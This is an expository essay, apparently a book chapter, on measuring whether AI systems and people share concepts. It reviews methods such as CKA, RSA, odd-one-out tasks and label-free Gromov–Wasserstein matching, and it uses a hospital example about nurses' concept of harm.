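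When Waehner and colleagues compared the EEG models with language models given descriptions of the scenes, CKA rose with the quality of the EEG model, but mKNN did not do so consistently. The Aristotelian hypothesis would suggest the reverse. They think low-level sensory features may dominate the close neighbours in EEG, while the overall arrangement reflects weaker similarities of meaning, but they did not test this. The comparison covered only 14 models and one television series, so it is only a reason not to assume that what systems share will always be their close neighbours.

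They also had to change the calibration. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, and an ordinary shuffle would destroy that resemblance and make the chance level too low. So they shifted one whole recording in time relative to the other, moving whatever ran past the end back to the beginning. For one pair of model families, raw mKNN rose with the size of the EEG model, but the chance level rose about as fast.

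### One world, shared data or shared architecture

If networks come to share neighbours, the Platonic explanation is that they are all learning about one world. Cifuentes (2026) examined when to expect such convergence in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*. A transducer is a simple mathematical model of a world that takes in actions, produces observations, and keeps track of the past through hidden states. Cifuentes proved that if two networks each contain a transducer, the two transducers can make nearly the same predictions and still have very different internal structures. But for two restricted types, called linear and predictive, the smallest transducers that make nearly the same predictions all map approximately onto a common one.

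So being in the same world leads networks to a shared structure if they build compact models of the right type. Experiments have found signs of the predictive type in real networks, but none had found the linear type when Cifuentes wrote. This makes the Platonic explanation possible but doesn't show that it is true.

Shared training data is a less exciting explanation. Most language models learn from much the same internet text, so similarities among them are not surprising. Similarities between language models and vision models trained without captions are harder to explain this way. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, and they tend to record the same things. Both kinds of data over-represent weddings, for example, and probably leave out uneventful nights on hospital wards. Networks could therefore converge on only the part of the world that people find worth recording.

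*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that models alone are unlikely to explain the similarity fully, because every arrangement depends on the probes as well as the model. If the images and captions used as probes already have a similar structure, two networks can look alike just by preserving it. The same could happen with the colour networks when their inputs already correlated.

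There is direct evidence that shared architecture contributes to the similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random connection strengths were more similar to one another than trained ones, which means much of the similarity existed before any learning. On this account, training makes models less similar, and some of the similarity that remains comes from their common design. The ResNet predictor also supports this explanation. The 17 vision models in the 204 pairs were all transformers, as were the language models, so that comparison could not test whether models with a different architecture would have converged too.

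Architecture explains why networks are similar better than it explains why similarity rises with model size. Large and small models of one family have nearly the same design, yet You and colleagues found that the larger ones generally shared more neighbours with vision models, so training must contribute something to the rise. It seems most likely that architecture and data produce much of the similarity and that learning about the world adds to it in capable models. None of these studies can separate the effect of the world itself from the effect of people's records of it, because every large network they used learned from such records.

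Even if the networks converged, that would not settle what their states are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for representation. For instance, two networks trained on the photographs in Shea's example of the camouflaged tanks could agree closely with each other because both detect morning light rather than tanks.

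At the hospital, two AI systems might have learned from the same archive of incident reports, in which staff recorded falls but seldom sedation. If both systems represented sedation as distant from harm, a high calibrated score would be good evidence that they agreed. But the ward manager would learn more from it about what staff had written down than about what had happened to the patients.

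## Bringing people into the comparison

Agreement between two AI systems about sedation is not evidence of what a nurse thinks about it. To compare a system with a nurse, the tester needs to know how she relates the same concepts to each other. Software can record the activation of every hidden unit in a network, but the tester can't get an equally complete record of a nurse's brain. The tester can only sample her conceptual role, by asking her questions or by recording her brain activity while she thinks.

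### Sampling a person's concepts

In a *similarity rating* task, a person rates how alike the concepts in each pair are, such as harm and injury or harm and sedation, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 7. A low rating counts as a long distance, and these distances can replace the distances between hidden units in Laakso and Cottrell's correlation. Ratings show how similar two concepts are overall but not in what respect. Two nurses may rate sedation and comfort as fairly similar for different reasons, one because both calm people down and the other because the ward offers both at bedtime.

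An *odd-one-out* task shows three items and asks which is least like the other two. Participants don't have to decide what a 5 on a rating scale means, and the third item supplies a context. Among sedation, a bed rail and a birthday cake, the cake is the odd one out, but if a painkiller replaces the cake, the bed rail is. The share of trials in which two items stay together, over many different third items, measures their similarity. But the items are usually photographs of objects, so details of a particular photograph can affect the result. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* gives the example of an apple. A widely used set of human judgements had only one picture of each object, so if the apple in the picture was red, redness counted towards the concept of an apple.

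*Feature listing* comes closest to what philosophers mean by conceptual role. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, had 16 people list adjectives for animals or American politicians, then asked 1,000 others yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart. Each answer records a link from one concept to another. The method misses whatever people can't express as an adjective. It is also open to the circularity charge again, because two people who both call a politician "interesting" may mean different things by the word. Marti and colleagues acknowledge this.

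Brain recordings don't depend on what people can put into words. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of the brain called *voxels*. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank-based relative of Laakso and Cottrell's method, can compare a person with a network by using the pattern of activity across voxels in place of the pattern across hidden units. This comparison shows which concepts produce similar patterns, but it reveals little about which thought leads to which, because blood flow lags behind thought by seconds.

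None of these methods captures much of the practical part of a role. A nurse's concept of harm leads her to fetch cold water for a burn, which she can't do inside a scanner.

### Choosing the odd one out

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two AI systems an odd-one-out test that 12,340 people had already taken online. The test used 1,854 everyday objects, which make about 1.06 billion possible triplets, and people's 4.7 million usable choices covered roughly 0.44% of them. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs of the objects, while ChatGPT-3.5, which could not take images, received each object's name and a short description. Both models are now several generations old.

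To fill in the missing comparisons, Du and colleagues used a program that gives each object a weight on each of a few dozen dimensions. No weight is negative and most are close to zero. The program counts objects as similar when they have high weights on the same dimensions, and it adjusts the weights until they predict the choices as well as possible. An earlier analysis of the human choices had produced 66 dimensions, so Du and colleagues kept 66 for each model.

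Of these dimensions, 38 appeared in all three systems, though a correlation of 0.2 was enough to count as a match. With a stricter threshold of 0.4, 42 of Gemini's dimensions and 31 of ChatGPT's matched a human one. All three had dimensions for animals, food and technology, but only people had dimensions for white, red and black. The models often divided things more finely, for example by separating frozen treats from hot drinks. In some triplets, people chose by colour while ChatGPT chose by a property such as "protective".

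Fodor and Lepore asked how anyone could know that two systems have the same dimensions. Here a model's dimension matches a human one when the same objects have high weights on both, so neither dimension has to be interpreted first. People labeled the dimensions afterwards, with terms such as "food-related", by looking at the objects with the highest weights.

Du and colleagues also found that asking a model and reading its activations can give different results. For 48 of the objects, the similarities implied by Qwen2-VL's choices had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, compared with only 0.42 for those calculated from its activations. Those activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so they may have missed some of the model's information about the objects. For the text model Llama 3.1, the correlations were 0.51 from choices and 0.49 from activations. A tester who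 reports how closely a system resembles people should therefore say which method produced the figure.

Similar choices can also be made for different reasons. Given an orange, a lemon and a tennis racket, a person might reject the racket because it isn't food, and a vision network might reject it because it isn't round. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) looks for such differences between people and a network for natural images, and reports 68 dimensions behind the people's choices and 70 behind the network's. People relied mostly on what things are, and the network mostly on how they look, even for some triplets where both made the same choice. The overall correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.55, so either set accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. A tester can use this kind of comparison to measure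 the problem raised by the months of agreement at the hospital.

### Language models and brain activity

When someone in a scanner looks at a picture of a bird, some of the brain's response is to the bird and some is to the shapes and colours on the screen. To separate the two, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025, *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*) used existing recordings of 17 people thinking about 180 concepts, including "table", "emotion" and "willingly". Each concept had appeared in sentences, in clouds of related words and beside pictures. The team looked for voxels that responded strongly to the same concepts in all three formats, and found them concentrated in three regions of the left hemisphere.

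They then used RSA on all 16,110 pairs of the 180 concepts to compare each region with 15 language models, some of which could also take images. Every model resembled every region more closely than it did when the researchers shuffled the concepts in the brain data. They reported each model's score at its best layer, but they also chose the best layer for the shuffled comparison, which guards against the inflation that Gröger and colleagues described. Adding the pictures raised the scores of the models that could use them, most of all in the region next to the visual areas.

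Larger models in the same family were no closer to the brain than smaller ones. However, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that larger and more capable models tend to match brains better. When one of those studies compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Some of the apparent trend may therefore come from width, as it did with CKA.

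The choice of method may also matter. In 22 of the 25 studies, researchers fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from a model's activations. The formula can rely on the activations that track brain activity and give the rest almost no weight. A good prediction therefore shows that the model contains the relevant information, but not that it arranges concepts as the brain does. Ryskina and colleagues also tried this method, and thought its flexibility had hidden the differences between their models. RSA is better suited to the test because it compares the two arrangements without reweighting them.

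Du and colleagues used RSA to compare their dimensions with fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs. They judged the models against dimensions derived from human choices, a more informative standard than a shuffled brain. ChatGPT's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human-derived ones, and Gemini's did about 85% as well. These percentages are easier to interpret than a bare correlation because they measure how far each model falls short of people.

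### People as the pass mark

Odd-one-out choices allow the same kind of comparison, since researchers can count how often people agree with one another. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, did this for three kinds of triplet. Guessing would give 33%:

| Kind of triplet | Agreement among people | Vision models before extra training | After |
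|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Things within one category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Items that test a category boundary | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

Before the extra training, many models could recognise a category boundary about as well as people, but they were bad at comparing broadly different things. One placed lizards near some plants and fruits, apparently because the images had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Two general-purpose models that handle text and images, one of them Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, so learning from language had not removed the problem.

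Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large vision model to predict human choices. They used it to generate a huge number of humanlike judgements about other photographs, then trained the remaining models to reproduce them. After training, the models represented lizards as more similar to other animals. They also became less certain about the triplets that people took longest to answer.

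Some of the scores are higher than the agreement among people. This can happen because Muttenthaler and colleagues scored the models against the majority choice. Suppose that 60% of people choose the first item in a triplet, 30% the second and 10% the third. Two people picked at random make the same choice 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), but a model that always chooses the first item matches the majority every time. A score above 62% therefore shows that a model is good at giving the usual answer, not that it is more human than people are.

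The retrained models had also learned from human choices, and a model trained for a test can pass it for that reason alone. They did improve at other tasks, such as classifying images from a single example, which suggests that they had learned more than how to pass the test. But a company selling a system to the hospital could train it on nurses' similarity judgements, so the tester would be wise to keep the probes secret.

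People can differ a lot even over common words. In another experiment, Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 people. Half were given a target animal, such as a finch, and said which of two other animals, such as a whale and a penguin, was more like it. The other half answered similar questions about politicians. Each person judged 36 pairs twice, and the two answers matched 88% of the time, so the answers were not random.

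Marti and colleagues then sorted people into groups with similar answers, adding a group only if it predicted the answers sufficiently better. Their procedure assumes that two people in the same group agree about as often as one person agrees with herself. Each group counts as one variant of the concept. With about 90 people for each word, they found 5 to 13 variants for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They estimated up to about 50 variants in the whole population with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. In their summary, they put the number at ten to thirty or more even for common nouns. Depending on the word, two people picked at random had the same variant 14% to 70% of the time for animals and 13% to 33% of the time for politicians.

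They also report that different people agreed on only 50% of answers on average, and on 33% for one concept. These can't be ordinary rates of agreement, because when a question has two possible answers, about half of all pairs of people agree even if opinion is evenly split, and more agree if it isn't. The estimates of variants are more reliable, since they depend on the individual answers and on the 88%.

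Hardly anyone noticed the variation. On most questions, people guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, regardless of the true figure. Staff on a ward may be just as confident that they all mean the same thing by "harm".

The publicity objection requires identical concepts for sharing a goal, and an AI system doesn't meet that condition. By Marti and colleagues' measure, most pairs of people don't meet a much weaker one, even for their concepts of some animals and of every politician tested. If people can share goals anyway, sharing a goal doesn't require identical concepts, and it would be odd to require them only of the AI system. A fairer question is whether the system's concepts are as similar to people's as people's concepts are to one another's.

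Fodor would probably say that two people who disagree about whether seals are graceful have the same concept of a seal but different beliefs about seals. The tester doesn't have to decide whether he is right. If the two people have different concepts, then people share goals without sharing concepts. If only their beliefs differ, they can still share a concept despite the disagreement. In either case, a system that differs from people only in the ways they differ from one another meets the same standard they do.

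The tester has to consider the kind of difference between the AI system and people as well as the amount, and so needs a separate pass mark for each area that matters on the ward, such as refusals of treatment.

The choice of people also matters, because the general public may disagree about sedation much more than experienced nurses do, which would make the pass mark too low. It is better to compare the system with each nurse in turn than with the average of their answers, which may not resemble any actual nurse's. The tester can then set those scores beside the scores for pairs of nurses. Even a system that passes may call for more caution than a new nurse with the same score, because one system installed on thirty wards will make the same mistake on all of them, while thirty nurses with slightly different ideas of harm can catch one another's mistakes.

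### What text leaves out

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) argues that language models already approximate human conceptual roles. The paper replies to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagined an octopus that learns to use the word "coconut" correctly by eavesdropping on human conversations but could never pick out a coconut. They concluded that a system trained only on text lacks meaning because its words have no connection to things.

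Piantadosi and Hill answer that reference doesn't determine what words mean to people either. Nobody can point to what "justice" refers to. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or sell them entirely online, and people would still understand that they were stamps because of how they relate to payment, letters and delivery. A model that has learned those relations has acquired part of the concept's role.

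Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach models the relations between concepts because human concepts produced the text. Physicists can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them, and a model may similarly be able to work back from sentences to the concepts behind them. Piantadosi and Hill say that whether models succeed is an empirical question, and they think models have partly succeeded so far.

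The natural reply is that much of a concept's role lies in its links to the senses and to action, and a system trained only on text lacks those links. Piantadosi and Hill concede most of this. They treat reference as one optional part of a role, and they accept that perceiving and acting in a world like ours may give a machine the most humanlike understanding. The remaining dispute is over how much of the role a text-only system lacks.

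Xu, Peng and colleagues tried to measure this with about 4,442 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025). People had already rated the words on 18 dimensions, such as how exciting each one is, how much people experience it by smell, and how much it involves moving the torso. Xu and colleagues asked four models for the same ratings. They then compared each model with individual people, using how similar people were to each other as the benchmark.

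GPT-4 was not measurably further from people than people were from one another on any of the seven dimensions that didn't ask directly about the senses or movement. The same was true of four of the six sensory dimensions and two of the five for movement. For GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, it was true of four of the first seven dimensions and none of the other eleven. This is good evidence for both sides, because text conveys a lot of a concept's role but conveys the bodily part least well, as the critics predicted.

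Text does convey some of what the senses provide. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models how similar various sensory stimuli were. The answers correlated with people's in all six datasets and reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral in which people arrange musical pitches. The two studies are compatible, because a model's answers can correlate with people's and still match them less closely than another person's would.

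The wording of some of these questions is a problem. In the example Xu and colleagues give, they asked the models how exciting "human beings think" each word is. A system could answer well by predicting people's answers, even if its own concepts are arranged differently. Du and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly which object was the odd one out. Answers to that kind of question are better evidence about a system's own concepts, though the system could still be imitating people.

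For the hospital, the differences that come from the system's lack of a body may matter less than they seem to. A system can classify a broken hip as a harm without having had one. Its judgments might be less reliable about how bad it is to be held down for an injection, which it has learned about only from descriptions. The tester can ask it about that directly.

### Choosing the probes

The choice of words or pictures in the probe set can change a score more than almost anything about the system. ViT-B, an image classifier in Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, got only 36% on triplets of broadly different things. It was in a group of models that all scored at least 82% on triplets at category boundaries. If we assume ViT-B scored 82% on those, it would get about 77% on a test with 90 boundary triplets and 10 broad ones, and about 41% if the proportions were reversed.

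Even when ViT-B is compared with people, its score reflects the mixture of triplets at least as much as its resemblance to them. On triplets at category boundaries, it scored at least 87% of the way from guessing to the level of agreement among people, but only about 10% of the way on triplets of broadly different things.

The same could happen at the hospital. If the probes are "burn", "bruise", "broken hip", "soup", "bicycle" and "mortgage", almost any competent system will group the injuries together and score well. If they include "sedated against his will", "locked in for her own safety" and "woken every two hours for checks", the same system may score much lower. Nurses would probably agree with each other less as well, so the pass mark has to be based on their agreement on the same probes. Marti and colleagues likewise expected that people would vary more on a test with more borderline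 items.

The tester should choose the probes before seeing any scores and draw them from situations that occur on the ward. The nurses may be evenly divided on some items, perhaps over whether locking a door at night harms a patient who wanders. In that case, the ward needs a policy on locked doors more than a better test, and siding with either half doesn't count as a failure for the system.

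## Matching concepts without labels

Every comparison so far has relied on labels, pairing two responses because the same photograph or word caused both. This avoids the circularity charge, but it uses something outside both systems to match their concepts before comparing the concepts' roles. So a high score can't show that role alone fixes content. Fodor could even count it in favour of his own view that concepts get their content from things in the world.

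Labels can also mislead. In Block's story, Bruce's "grug" matches Walter's "beer" better than it matches Walter's "grug". If a hospital AI system had learned to treat "harm" as whatever leads to a written complaint, its "harm" would most closely match the nurse's concept of a complaint. Pairing its "harm" with the nurse's "harm" would lower the similarity score without revealing why.

In a stricter test, the tester matches concepts across the systems without seeing their labels, using only the distances between concepts within each system. The tester then uses the labels to count the correct matches.

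### Four concepts with the names removed

The two small systems from the worked example each have four concepts, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair them. The correlation of distances for each is as follows:

| Pairing | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.986 |
| Harm and pain swapped | 0.96 |
| Help and money swapped | 0.93 |
| Both of these swaps | 0.93 |
| Harm and pain paired with help and money (4 ways) | 0.44 to 0.51 |
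| The other 16, including harm and help swapped (−0.29) | Below 0 |

The correct pairing scores only slightly higher than the wrong one, which swaps harm and pain. The distances clearly show that harm and pain are close together in both systems, but they barely distinguish one from the other. Swapping the two is a *near-symmetry*, a rearrangement that leaves almost all the distances unchanged. Only the distances to money favor the correct pairing, because money is farther from harm than from pain in both systems. The distances to help slightly favor the wrong pairing. If money in system B had been equally far from harm and pain, the wrong pairing would have scored higher.

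At the hospital, this would be a bad mistake, because sedating everyone on the ward is one way to make sure that nobody there is in pain.

### ABSURDIST

In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) automated the search for a pairing. They wanted to answer Fodor's demand for publicity by replacing it with *correspondence*. If John thinks mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows they grow from spores, their concepts of a mushroom aren't identical, but they correspond if they play equivalent roles in the two systems. Correspondence is stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may resemble Joan's concept of a crocodile, but his concept of a crocodile corresponds to hers because it resembles hers more.

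Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, works only with the distances inside each system:

1. Create one unit for every possible match between a concept in A and a concept in B, and give each unit an activation close to 0.5.
2. Raise a unit's activation if its two concepts have similar distances to other concepts. A pair of distances counts for more if the concepts at their far ends already seem to match.
3. Lower the activation if either concept also has a strong match elsewhere.
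4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times, then accept the matches with an activation above 0.55.

The change at each step depends on α*E* + β*R* − χ*I*, where *R* is the support from distances, *I* is the competition from other matches, and *E* is any outside evidence that the two concepts belong together. The weights α, β and χ add up to 1. If α is zero, the matching uses only internal relations.

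Goldstone and Rogosky tested this on random points in a square, which they copied into a second system with small random shifts. When the shifts were about 0.3% of the square's width, ABSURDIST matched every point correctly in fewer than half of the runs with three points, 74% of those with five and 92% of those with fifteen. Adding points creates more possible mismatches, but it also gives each point a more distinctive set of relations to the others.

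The algorithm could separate two points whose distances to the other points formed the same list (187, 278, 333 and 400), because it also used which point each distance led to. It could also leave concepts unmatched. If only Joan has a concept of a truffle and only John has one of a morel, ABSURDIST can match the concepts they share without matching the truffle to the morel. A tester needs this option because the system may have nothing that corresponds to the nurse's concept of consent.

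The shifts were tiny, though. When Goldstone and Rogosky doubled them to 0.6%, ABSURDIST got all fifteen points right in only 17% of runs. That is still far better than guessing, which would succeed less than once in a trillion tries, but two people's concepts surely differ by more than 0.6%.

A small amount of outside information greatly improved ABSURDIST's matching. With fifteen points and 0.6% shifts, it found 31% of the correct matches unaided. The experimenters then started one correct match at full strength. If this had helped only that match, the figure would have risen to at most 35.6%, but it rose much further because each secure match helps to settle others. Using internal relations and outside evidence together also worked better than relying on either alone. Goldstone and Rogosky concluded that the usual choice between a concept's role and its links to the world is a false one.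 That seems right for finding matches, but less clearly right for settling what the matched concepts mean.

### From random points to real concepts

Random points have no meaning, so real concepts might still have lacked distinctive relations. Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, built separate conceptual systems from text, labelled images and labelled audio, based on which things tend to occur together in each. They then paired the text concepts with the image concepts in many different ways and tested whether the similarities within the two systems matched better when more of the pairs were correct.

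The correlation between accuracy and the match between similarities was only 0.16 with 10 concepts, but it rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Adding the audio system as a third view of the same things helped most when there were few concepts. So did choosing words that children learn early, which may be one reason children can learn so many names with so little instruction.

These results show that the information for matching concepts exists, but they don't show that a search would find the correct pairing. Roads and Love sampled pairings whose accuracy they already knew, and the number of possible pairings of 300 concepts has 615 digits. Some wrong pairings also scored better than the correct one, especially in small sets of concepts. People had labeled most of the images and sounds, so human concepts had already shaped both sides of the comparison.

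Near-symmetries appeared here as well. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by only 0.16% on average, while swapping concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered it by 1.31%. The likely mistakes are therefore between similar concepts, which is good for most purposes. But whoever is running the ward needs to distinguish "sedated at his own request" from "sedated against his will", and these concepts are about as similar as two fruits are.

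### Matching colours and objects

Most later work uses *Gromov–Wasserstein matching*, which looks for the pairing that best preserves distances. It minimises

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

where *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between items *i* and *j* in one system, *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between *k* and *l* in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the share of item *i* that the method assigns to item *k*. If *i* goes with *k* and *j* goes with *l*, the two distances should be equal, and any difference adds to the total.

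Unlike a correlation, this total depends on scale, so the tester must first remove differences in scale. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), which compares the emotions of people and AI models, does this by replacing each similarity in one system with the similarity of the same rank in the other. In the four-concept example, halving the distances in B is enough. The squared differences over the six pairs then sum to 0.52 for the correct pairing, 1.02 with harm and pain swapped, and 27 with harm and help swapped.

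Larger problems are harder to solve because a search can settle on a pairing that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. Researchers therefore start the search from many places and keep the result with the lowest total, which they can do without looking at the labels.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, applied the method to 93 colours. They had similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They asked two language models for the same ratings, giving each colour as the kind of code that web designers use. For comparison, they also calculated distances in RGB and LAB, two standard ways of describing colours with three numbers. The table compares each set of ratings or distances with those of people with typical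 vision:

| Compared with typical vision | Correlation, using labels | Colours matched without labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Guessing would match about 1% of the colours. GPT-4 and LAB have fairly similar correlations but very different matching rates, so hiding the labels reveals a difference that barely shows in the ordinary comparison. GPT-4 did slightly worse with patches of colour instead of codes, but the match was still good.

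The last row shows why label-free matching should not be the pass mark for sharing a concept. GPT-4 matches people with typical colour vision far better than colour-blind people do, yet colour-blind people share many goals with everyone else, including some that involve colour, such as stopping at red lights. A high matching rate is strong evidence of similar structure, but a low one may result from a local difference that causes the whole search to fail. Kawakita and colleagues also averaged the ratings within each group, which hides differences between individuals.

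Objects are harder to match than colours. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared vision networks with the same human odd-one-out choices that Du and colleagues used, for 1,854 objects. Networks trained on images with captions matched about 20% of the objects correctly, compared with about 0.05% by chance. Networks trained on images without captions or category names did no better than chance on individual objects, but somewhat better than chance on categories such as animals and vehicles. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that language helps to produce the finer distinctions. If so, a system trained on language has an advantage in matching human concepts, even if it has no bodily experience.

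### Matching without shared probes

In the colour and object experiments, both sides responded to the same items, so a correct pairing was certain to exist. Newer methods also work without shared items. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method for translating between *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that language models produce for whole passages. The researchers gave one million passages to one model and a different million to another. They trained a translator to turn the first model's embeddings into ones that a separate network could not distinguish from the second model's. Translating an embedding there and back also had to recover the original, and similar passages had to stay similar after translation.

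They tested the translators on new passages in batches of 8,192. In translations between five text models, the embedding nearest the translation was the correct one for 82% to 100% of passages. Some of these results are weak evidence, because three of the models share a base model, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly without translation. But the method also worked between models with different bases, where the untranslated embeddings matched almost nothing.

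The method was less dependable elsewhere. On medical records, which differ from the Wikipedia material used in training, accuracy between models with different bases ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to or from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. In one test, accuracy was still 81% when one side's data was cut to 50,000 embeddings, which is more passages than a nurse would rate, but it fell to 1% when the data was cut to 10,000.

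*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès et al., October 2026) reported the first success at matching large sets of images and captions without any pairs. The method groups the images and the captions into 30 clusters each, then matches image clusters to caption clusters by comparing how similar the clusters within each set are to one another. After repeating this many times, it looks for the rotation that best fits all the images onto all the captions. On average, 15.4% of the candidate captions were closer to an image than its true caption was, compared with 50% by chance and 0.06% for a version of CLIP trained on 400 million pairs. On this task, vec2vec was close to chance.

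So the match is real but coarse. It put 47% of pictures into the right one of ten categories, but was far too imprecise to find the right caption. The matching worked better when the two arrangements were more alike, as measured by CKA. Giving it up to a hundred known pairs also improved it considerably, just as a known match had helped ABSURDIST.

People's brains match each other much more precisely, at least for pictures. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. The researchers fitted rotations between the recordings using only photographs that no two people had both seen, then tested them on 515 that all eight had seen. For 78% of these, the rotations matched one person's response to another person's response to the same photograph, when chance would give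 0.2%. Fitting the rotations with pairs already known to match raised this only to about 88%.

That result sets a demanding human standard for label-free matching, and nobody has shown that an AI system can meet it for concepts like harm. The result also depended on a processing step in which Marcos-Manchón and colleagues extracted whatever stayed constant in the recordings when the same person saw the same photograph again. Without this step, Gromov–Wasserstein matching got only about 1% right.

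Even these methods rely partly on the two sides having similar experience. The two sets of photographs or passages came from the same collection, so each side had encountered the same kinds of things about equally often. A nurse and an AI system have very different histories. If the AI system has read mostly about lawsuits and the nurse has mostly changed dressings, their concepts may be hard to match, even if the ones they share have similar roles.

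### Mirror images

*Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano et al., 2026) proves when a label-free match has a single right answer. It assumes that two models represent the same kind of data, that each keeps different data points apart, and that the tester measures the same distances in both. Under these assumptions, the distances and the distribution of points determine the match if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning that no rearrangement of the points preserves both the distances between them and how common each one is.

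If people were spread evenly over a globe, it would look the same however we turned it, so no one could work out which place is which. If one city were crowded, we could still spin the globe around an axis through that city without changing how it looks. A second crowded city would prevent this but leave a mirror image, which a suitably placed third city would rule out. Syrota and colleagues proved that an arbitrarily small change to the data can break any symmetry, and that data without symmetry stay that way under any sufficiently small change. Perfectly symmetrical data are therefore the exception.

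But near-symmetries are common enough to cause trouble. When Syrota and colleagues matched two models of celebrity faces without labels, their method succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts and matched faces with their mirror images in the other seven. Faces turned left are about as common as faces turned right, and flipping every picture changes none of the distances, so almost nothing in the data shows which match is correct.

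Their guarantee also depends on the choice of distance. They measured distances by how much the pictures themselves change as one moves through a model's space. For two kinds of model trained on the same handwritten digits, these distances had a correlation above 0.97, compared with 0.71 for straight-line distances. The tester can't compute distances like these from a nurse's similarity ratings.

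Moral concepts may also have a mirror image, with injuring opposed to healing, insulting to praising, and stealing to giving. If the concepts around harm were related to each other in the same way as those around help, a label-free match could pair the nurse's goal that no one be harmed with a system's goal that no one be helped, and still score well. Real concepts probably aren't that symmetrical. Killing, for example, has no everyday opposite with the same place among acts of help. But relying on this asymmetry without checking it would be reckless.

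### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the external world. Any four things stand in *some* relation with a given four-part structure. For example, we could match four mugs to harm, pain, help and money, and assign each pair of mugs the distance between the matching concepts in system A. The mugs would then stand in a relation with exactly the same structure as the concepts. So the claim that the mugs stand in some relation with this structure implies only that there are at least four mugs.

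In *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023) consider how this objection applies to their finding that language models and brains arrange words alike. The finding would be trivial if it showed only that some relation in the brain mirrors the model's arrangement.

But the tester specifies the relation in advance, as the distance between activation patterns or the similarity that a nurse reports, and most systems will not have a matching structure under that relation. The LAB distances for the 93 colours did not. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes the trivial reading from another, on which we learn the structure of the relations between things but not which things have it. Specifying the relation in advance answers the trivial reading but not the other.

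It also needs a reason to choose one relation over others. Distance between activation patterns is easy to compute, but that doesn't show that the system uses it. If later layers don't use the distance between harm and pain, that distance is little better than the numbers assigned to the mugs.

### Inversions and duplicates

John Locke imagined that a violet might look to one person the way a marigold looks to another, even though both used the colour words correctly. In the modern version, called the *inverted spectrum*, one person's experiences of red and green are swapped relative to another's. If the swap kept all the similarities between colours the same, no comparison of similarities could detect it.

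The colour results make a simple swap less plausible. Matching GPT-4's similarity ratings to the average human ratings without labels paired most of the 93 colours correctly, which would be very unlikely if swapping red and green left the similarities unchanged. Someone with swapped experiences would therefore probably give noticeably different ratings. But this applies only to cases where two people have the same set of experiences in a different order. Someone else's colour experiences could be wholly unlike ours and still have the same uneven structure, and matching without labels would then pair them with ours perfectly.

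A tester is less concerned with experiences of colour than with what a goal is about, where *duplicates* pose a comparable problem. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person on Earth and their duplicate on the other planet have concepts with identical internal roles, but the person on Earth thinks about water and the duplicate thinks about the other liquid. Goldstone and Rogosky acknowledge that ABSURDIST can't identify what in the world its matched concepts correspond to.

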